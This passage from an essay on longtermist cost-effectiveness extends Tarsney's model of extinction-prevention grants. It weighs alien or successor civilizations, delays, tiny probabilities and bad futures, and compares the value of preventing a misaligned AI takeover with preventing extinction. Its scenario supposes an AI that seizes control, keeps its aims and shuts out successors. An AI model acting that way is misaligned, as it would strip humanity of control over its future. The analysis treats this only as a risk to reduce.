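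Longer delays cause larger losses. A successor that starts 66 million years late would still have about 19% fewer stars in year one billion, when most of the settled stars lie outside the Milky Way. The expansion of the universe would add to the loss by carrying some galaxies out of reach. Tarsney's model therefore somewhat overstates how much positive events reduce the value of preventing extinction. The correction is modest for a prompt successor but becomes substantial if the successor takes tens of millions of years or more.

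### Whether successors would be as good

To cancel the whole difference in value between humanity surviving and going extinct, a replacement also has to be as valuable as humanity would have been. If it produces 90% as much value, a tenth of the difference remains every year after it arrives, until a catastrophe ends it.

Shared evolutionary pressures give some reason for optimism. A species descended from other apes would probably care for its young and enjoy company, and any species that builds a civilization must be able to cooperate. But people have disagreed deeply about how to treat strangers and animals, so a similar evolutionary origin doesn't guarantee similar moral views.

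The forum post *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming* argues that impartiality requires someone who values things only because humans value them to also value things only because aliens value them. This argument counters a simple preference for our own species. It has less force for someone who thinks suffering is bad whoever causes it, since that person needs to know how much suffering the aliens would cause. There is no evidence on that, but for anyone who thinks humanity's better values were partly luck, it seems reasonable to guess that an alien civilization would be somewhat less valuable than ours.

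### Comparing takeover with extinction

These estimates allow a rough comparison between preventing an AI takeover and preventing extinction from another cause. Let d be the share of humanity's future space that other civilizations would eventually settle if humanity died out. Let v be the value of their using a region, as a fraction of the value of humans using it, and let k be the same fraction for a misaligned AI. If the AI would take all of humanity's space and keep everyone else out, then

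value of preventing takeover ÷ value of preventing extinction = (1 − k) / (1 − d·v)

Suppose that aliens would eventually take two thirds of the space after human extinction, that they are as good as humans, and that the AI's civilization is worth nothing. AI takeover is then three times as bad as extinction, because the aliens reduce the loss from extinction to a third of the value. Takeover itself is no worse than it would be in an empty universe.

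The share d depends on how many other civilizations would reach a typical region after we did. If they arise independently and m of them would arrive on average, the chance that at least one does is 1 − e^(−m). A d of two thirds corresponds to an m of about 1.1, which is plausible if expanding civilizations are as common as the self-indication assumption implies. In the simulated world with the 20-billion-year wait, the Center on Long-Term Risk finds that a civilization from Earth would get only about half the space it could reach with no competitors. The same neighbors would presumably take much of our half if we were gone. If m is only 0.1, d falls to about 10% and the ratio to 1.1.

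The next table keeps d at two thirds and varies the values of aliens and the AI.

| Value of aliens compared with humans | AI worth nothing | AI worth half as much as humans |
|---|---|---|
| As good | 3 | 1.5 |
| Half as good | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Worth nothing | 1 | 0.5 |

The ratio falls below one when the AI's civilization has considerable value and the aliens' has little, so the result supports work on reducing takeover risk only under some moral views. If the AI's civilization had minus half the value of a human one, and the aliens' were as valuable as a human one, the ratio would rise to 4.5.

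*Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming* takes the case for successors further by considering the hypothesis that little value is lost if humanity never creates a spacefaring civilization. It concludes that this would greatly reduce the long-term value of preventing extinction from nuclear or biological weapons. In the formula, the hypothesis requires d·v to be close to one. Aliens would have to take nearly all of our space, use it about as well as we would, and arrive early enough to lose little value from the delay. If the delay alone reduced the value by a fifth, the threefold advantage would shrink to about 2.1.

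## Computing the expected value when the rate is uncertain

Whether a given rate of successors should change a decision depends on how much value the grant could lose. Tarsney's benchmark of 1 V from $1 million for global health is based on the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate that vitamin A supplements save a life for about $3,000. At that price, $1 million saves about 333 lives, or 10,000 quality-adjusted life years at 30 healthy years per life.

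### Inputs and break-even rates

For the extinction grant, Tarsney deliberately picks low numbers. A workforce of 5 billion supplies about 10¹⁶ hours of labor over 1,000 years, and $1 million buys about 20,000 hours. If all that labor would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, and every hour contributes equally, p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. This is almost certainly too low, since early work on a neglected problem should achieve more per hour than average.

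| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability p | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | equal share of one percentage point |
| Yearly value on Earth | 6 × 10⁵ V | 6 billion healthy life years |
| Yearly value per settled star | 3 × 10⁴ V | 300 million people per star |
| Speed of settlement | a tenth of light speed | cautious guess |
| Last year that counts | 5 × 10⁸ without settlement, 10¹⁴ with it | Earth becomes too hot; the last stars burn out |

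On these inputs, the extinction grant beats the health grant if the combined rate of both kinds of nullifying events is below about 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ per year, or one every 7,400 years. Without space settlement, the break-even rate is 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per year, or one every 83 million years.

| Total rate r per year | Value with settlement | Value without settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.32 V | 0.00012 V |
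| 10⁻⁵ | 3.32 × 10⁴ V | 0.0012 V |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.74 × 10⁷ V | 0.012 V |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.15 × 10⁹ V | 0.12 V |
| 10⁻⁸ | 4.49 × 10¹¹ V | 1.19 V |

These values are Tarsney's, except the one for 10⁻⁷ with settlement, where he gives 1.45 × 10⁹ V but his equation yields 1.15 × 10⁹ V. For 10⁻⁸, his text gives 4.39 × 10¹² V, about ten times the figure in his table, but the equation matches the table.

With settlement, lowering r from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ multiplies the value by 10,000, because the difference lasts ten times as long and the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time. Lowering r from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ multiplies the value by only about 24, because over that timescale settlers fill the Milky Way, and stars beyond it are scarce.

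### Positive events on their own

Suppose that no catastrophes happen in the far future and that positive events occur at Tarsney's maximum rate of 10⁻⁶ per year. With settlement, the grant is still worth 4.74 × 10⁷ V, so positive events alone can't make it worth less than the health grant. Without settlement, it is worth 0.012 V, which is less.

A much lower rate would also be enough in the steady state model. The grant is worth 0.79 V if a new intelligent species would take 66 million years to evolve on average, and 1.5 V if it would take 132 million. With p this low, doubling the average wait changes the verdict, and nobody can estimate the wait to within a factor of two.

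But p may well be much higher. When T is far enough away, the steady state value is about p · vₑ / r, so the break-even rate is roughly p · vₑ, the success probability times the yearly value. Tarsney cites Benjamin Todd's estimate that $100 billion could cut extinction risk by one percentage point, which implies a p of at least 10⁻⁷ if returns don't increase with spending. At p = 10⁻⁷, the break-even rate is 0.06 per year, or one event every 17 years. If the rate is at the ceiling for positive events, the grant is worth 60,000 V even if nobody leaves the Solar System.

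Positive events at the ceiling defeat the grant only if p is below about 1.7 × 10⁻¹², roughly 80 times Tarsney's figure. Tarsney uses published figures on biotechnology risk to derive values of p from 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, a range that includes this threshold.

### Why a safer future makes successors matter more

The next table adds positive events at the ceiling to futures with different rates of catastrophe, using the equation with settlement.

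| Negative rate per year | No positive events | Positive rate of 10⁻⁶ | Value divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.32 V | 3.19 V | 1.04 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.74 × 10⁷ V | 1.0 × 10⁷ V | 4.7 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.15 × 10⁹ V | 3.9 × 10⁷ V | 29 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 4.49 × 10¹¹ V | 4.65 × 10⁷ V | about 10,000 |

Positive events matter most in safe futures, as in the steady state model, but their effect is far larger with settlement. At a negative rate of 10⁻⁸, most of the value would have come hundreds of millions of years later, by which time a successor would almost certainly exist.

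Much of the ten-thousandfold drop comes from assuming that a successor inherits all of humanity's stars at once. If each new civilization instead starts from nothing, but is otherwise as good and as durable as ours, extinction delays a history of about 100 million years by one million years. The grant then keeps a/(a + b) of its value, where a is the negative rate and b is the positive rate. That is about 1%, or 4.4 × 10⁹ V, which is about a hundred times what the equation gives.

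This matters for the "time of perils" hypothesis, which says that extinction risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Longtermists often rely on it because a high risk that never fell would soon end civilization anyway. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad considers a world where extinction risk is 20% per century and later falls to 0.01%, and where someone cuts this century's risk by a tenth. The cut is worth about 160 times the value of the present century if the high risk lasts two centuries, but only about a tenth of the present century's value if it lasts fifty.

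Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far, so soon. He thinks the hope that humanity will become wiser is too vague to support a drop of several orders of magnitude. He takes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In that model, richer societies spend more on safety, but risk comes from consumption, while the people most worried about extinction mainly fear new technology. Thorstad does not address the argument that advanced AI itself could end the dangerous period.

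Even if Thorstad is wrong, the hypothesis only lowers the negative rate. His model has no successors. Adding them at Tarsney's ceiling, also 0.01% per century, reduces the value of the cut from 160 centuries to about 80. Removing all later extinction risk would then raise the value only to about 160, whereas without successors it would grow without limit.

### Averaging over rates

So far each calculation has used a single value of r, but nobody knows r to within several orders of magnitude. We should therefore calculate the grant's value at each possible rate and average the results. Averaging the rates first gives a very different answer. Suppose r is equally likely to be 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁸. The average rate is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, at which the grant is worth 53 V with settlement. Averaging the grant's values at the two rates instead gives about 2.2 × 10¹¹ V, nearly all of it from the lower rate.

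Tarsney uses this to answer the objection that r may be too high. He relies on minimum credences that only an overconfident person would deny, because the result of a full probability distribution would depend heavily on guesses about its extremes. He assumes a one-in-a-thousand chance that civilization eventually settles space and, given settlement, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is at most 10⁻⁶. Together these have a probability of one in a million, and a millionth of 4.74 × 10⁷ V is 47.4 V, so the grant has the higher expected value even if r is probably far too high.

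If positive events occur at 10⁻⁶ per year, this condition on r holds only if the rate of catastrophes is zero. But the argument still works if r is somewhat higher. With both rates at 10⁻⁶ per year, the same credences still give an expected value of 10 V.

Averaging also limits how much positive events reduce the grant's expected value. With a negative rate of 10⁻⁸ and the earlier 10% chance that no successor would ever come, the grant is worth about 4.5 × 10¹⁰ V, even if successors otherwise come at the ceiling rate. If they were certain to come at that rate, the grant would be worth only 4.65 × 10⁷ V.

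The philosopher Richard Chappell defends this way of reasoning in *X-risk agnosticism*. He is unsure how to estimate existential risk, so he spreads his credence over several approaches and arrives at roughly 1% for this century. He treats later risk the same way, giving some weight to a time of perils because settlements might spread so far apart that no disaster could reach them all, or safely aligned AI might improve defenses more than weapons. He argues that ruling both out would take more confidence than anyone should have, though he doesn't claim that either is likely.

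In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on his blog Reflective Altruism, Thorstad complains that defenders of existential risk work assign "nontrivial probability" to very high values without any substantial new argument for the claims he has challenged. He is right that a small credence needs a reason too, especially when the conclusion depends on it. But rejecting Tarsney's first minimum requires more than 99.9% confidence that a civilization that survives another thousand years will never settle space, which is also a strong claim. The second minimum seems harder to defend, because we have no experience of technological civilizations that last even a thousand years.

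### Tiny probabilities

The drawback of the reply from uncertainty is that its result depends on very small probabilities. The 47.4 V depends on a one-in-a-million chance about the future, multiplied by a p of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Tarsney also considers a one-in-a-million chance of a future in which computers powered by whole stars run enormous numbers of happy minds. He values this at 10²⁰ V per star per year, though his assumption of 10²⁵ happy lives per star implies 10²¹. Adding this and a small chance of much faster settlement raises the minimum to 1.6 × 10¹¹ V, but most of that depends on several very unlikely assumptions all being true. He thinks the grant's advantage could depend on a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less.

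Many people think it is reasonable to decline such a gamble. Friedman and colleagues add that expected value reasoning applies to more than star-powered computers. If a stranger claims supernatural powers and promises even more happiness in return for your wallet, a tiny chance that the stranger is honest could outweigh everything in the model. A person who counts the computers but ignores the stranger is already limiting which small probabilities matter, and needs to say where the limit is.

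*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) proposes a rule that requires us to choose an option only if it stochastically dominates the alternative. An option does so if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Taken alone, a long shot never dominates a safe bet, because the safe bet is more likely to deliver a modest gain. But someone who cares about the total value in the world is also very uncertain how much there is already. Once we add that uncertainty to both options, the one with the higher expected value often becomes dominant. Dominance is much harder to achieve when the option's advantage depends on a minuscule chance of an extreme payoff, so the rule lets us decline some of these gambles.

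Tarsney considers the extinction grant a borderline case for the rule, though he leans towards thinking that the rule requires the grant when it has the higher expected value. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) also argues that refusing all such gambles conflicts with three very plausible principles, one of which is that preferences shouldn't run in a circle.

The worry is much weaker if p is higher. Friedman and colleagues cite the blogger Scott Alexander, who thinks $30 million could probably reduce the chance of an apocalypse by much more than 0.0001%. Even a reduction of 0.0001% implies a p of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per million dollars, over a million times Tarsney's. Positive events make the worry slightly worse, because the grant then does good mainly if no successor would have come, which is one more assumption. But if the chance of no successor is 10%, this adds little to the worry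 when the probabilities are already around 10⁻¹⁴.

### Very bad futures

Space settlement could also go badly. Settlers might take factory farming with them, or the computers around stars might run minds that suffer. For his minimum values, Tarsney assumes that, outside the extremely good futures, a settled star has non-negative value on average. Friedman and colleagues call this assumption unjustified. They compare an ordinary good future, worth 10⁴ V per star per year, with a terrible one worth −10²⁰ V, and conclude that the average turns negative if the terrible future is more than 10⁻¹⁴ times as likely as the good one.

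The ratio should be 10⁴/10²⁰, or 10⁻¹⁶. With Tarsney's value of 3 × 10⁴ V per star, it is 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. The objection is therefore stronger than those who raised it thought, and 47.4 V is not a true minimum. The sign of the result depends on whether extremely good futures are more likely than extremely bad ones of the same size. If the good futures are twice as likely, half of their value remains after subtracting the bad ones. Friedman and colleagues think the good futures probably outweigh the bad, so they don't expect the correction to overturn Tarsney's conclusion.

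The possibility of terrible futures can count in favor of a grant for work on AI, because preventing a takeover by an AI that would create suffering makes one such future less likely. Preventing extinction, by contrast, makes both good and bad futures more likely.

### The first thousand years

Friedman and colleagues object that the model skips the first 1,000 years. This objection concerns the size of p, which events in those years can greatly reduce. Suppose a grant lowers the chance of extinction in the next decade by 10⁻⁷, and that events that erase the grant's effect then occur at a rate of 1% per year until year 1,000. Only about 1/22,000 of the initial effect remains, so p is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹². In the steady state model with r at 10⁻⁶, this reduces the grant's value from 60,000 V to 2.7 V.

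In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad gives a more general reason for doubt: studies of persistence suggest that most actions have no large lasting effect. He allows that tracking dangerous asteroids may be an exception. Preventing extinction generally seems less open to this doubt, because survivors can have descendants without anyone maintaining the original project.

Preventing extinction also benefits the people alive today, and no later event can erase that benefit. Friedman and colleagues estimate that saving 7 billion people with 40 years left each would add 28 billion healthy life years, but the correct product is 280 billion, or 2.8 × 10⁷ V. At Tarsney's p, this benefit adds almost nothing to the expected value. But a grant that lowers the chance of imminent extinction by 10⁻⁷ is worth 2.8 V from present lives alone, so it beats the health grant whatever happens after those people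 die.

### Recomputing for AI takeover

For AI takeover, the target state is a civilization with good aims, and an AI civilization after a takeover is assumed to be worth nothing. The table uses Tarsney's p, star counts and values, with a negative rate of 10⁻⁸ per year. The positive rate after a takeover, 10⁻⁹ per year, is purely illustrative and represents an AI that almost always keeps successors out and retains its own aims.

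| Positive rate per year | No settlement | Settlement, replacement inherits the stars | Settlement, replacement starts from nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ (Tarsney's ceiling) | 0.012 V | 4.7 × 10⁷ V | 4.4 × 10⁹ V |
| 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ (new species after a mass extinction) | 0.48 V | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ V | 1.8 × 10¹¹ V |
| 10⁻⁹ (assumed after takeover) | 1.1 V | 3.1 × 10¹¹ V | 4.1 × 10¹¹ V |

An AI whose aims improved would already hold the stars it had settled, whereas a new species on Earth would start from nothing. With settlement, preventing a takeover is therefore worth about 1.7 times as much as preventing a mass extinction with the same p (3.1 × 10¹¹ V against 1.8 × 10¹¹ V). The ratio rises to about 70 only if successors after an extinction arise at the ceiling rate. If there is a 10% chance that the AI would not keep successors out, the grant loses at most about 10% of its value.

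The value of p matters more than any of this for the comparison with global health. As another illustration, suppose $1 million lowers the probability of takeover by two in a billion, and the chance of a good future is again 60% under human control and 10% after a takeover. Then p is one in a billion, 50,000 times Tarsney's figure, and every entry in the table rises in proportion. The grant is worth about 54,000 V without settlement, and about 590 V even with positive events at the ceiling. If the AI's civilization were worth half as much as a good human one, these values would halve.

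The negative rate of 10⁻⁸ is probably the most optimistic input, because it means good aims last 100 million years on average. If they last only 10,000 years, the grant is worth 6 V without settlement and about 170,000 V with it. In that case, adding positive events at the ceiling lowers the value by 1% without settlement and by 4% with it.
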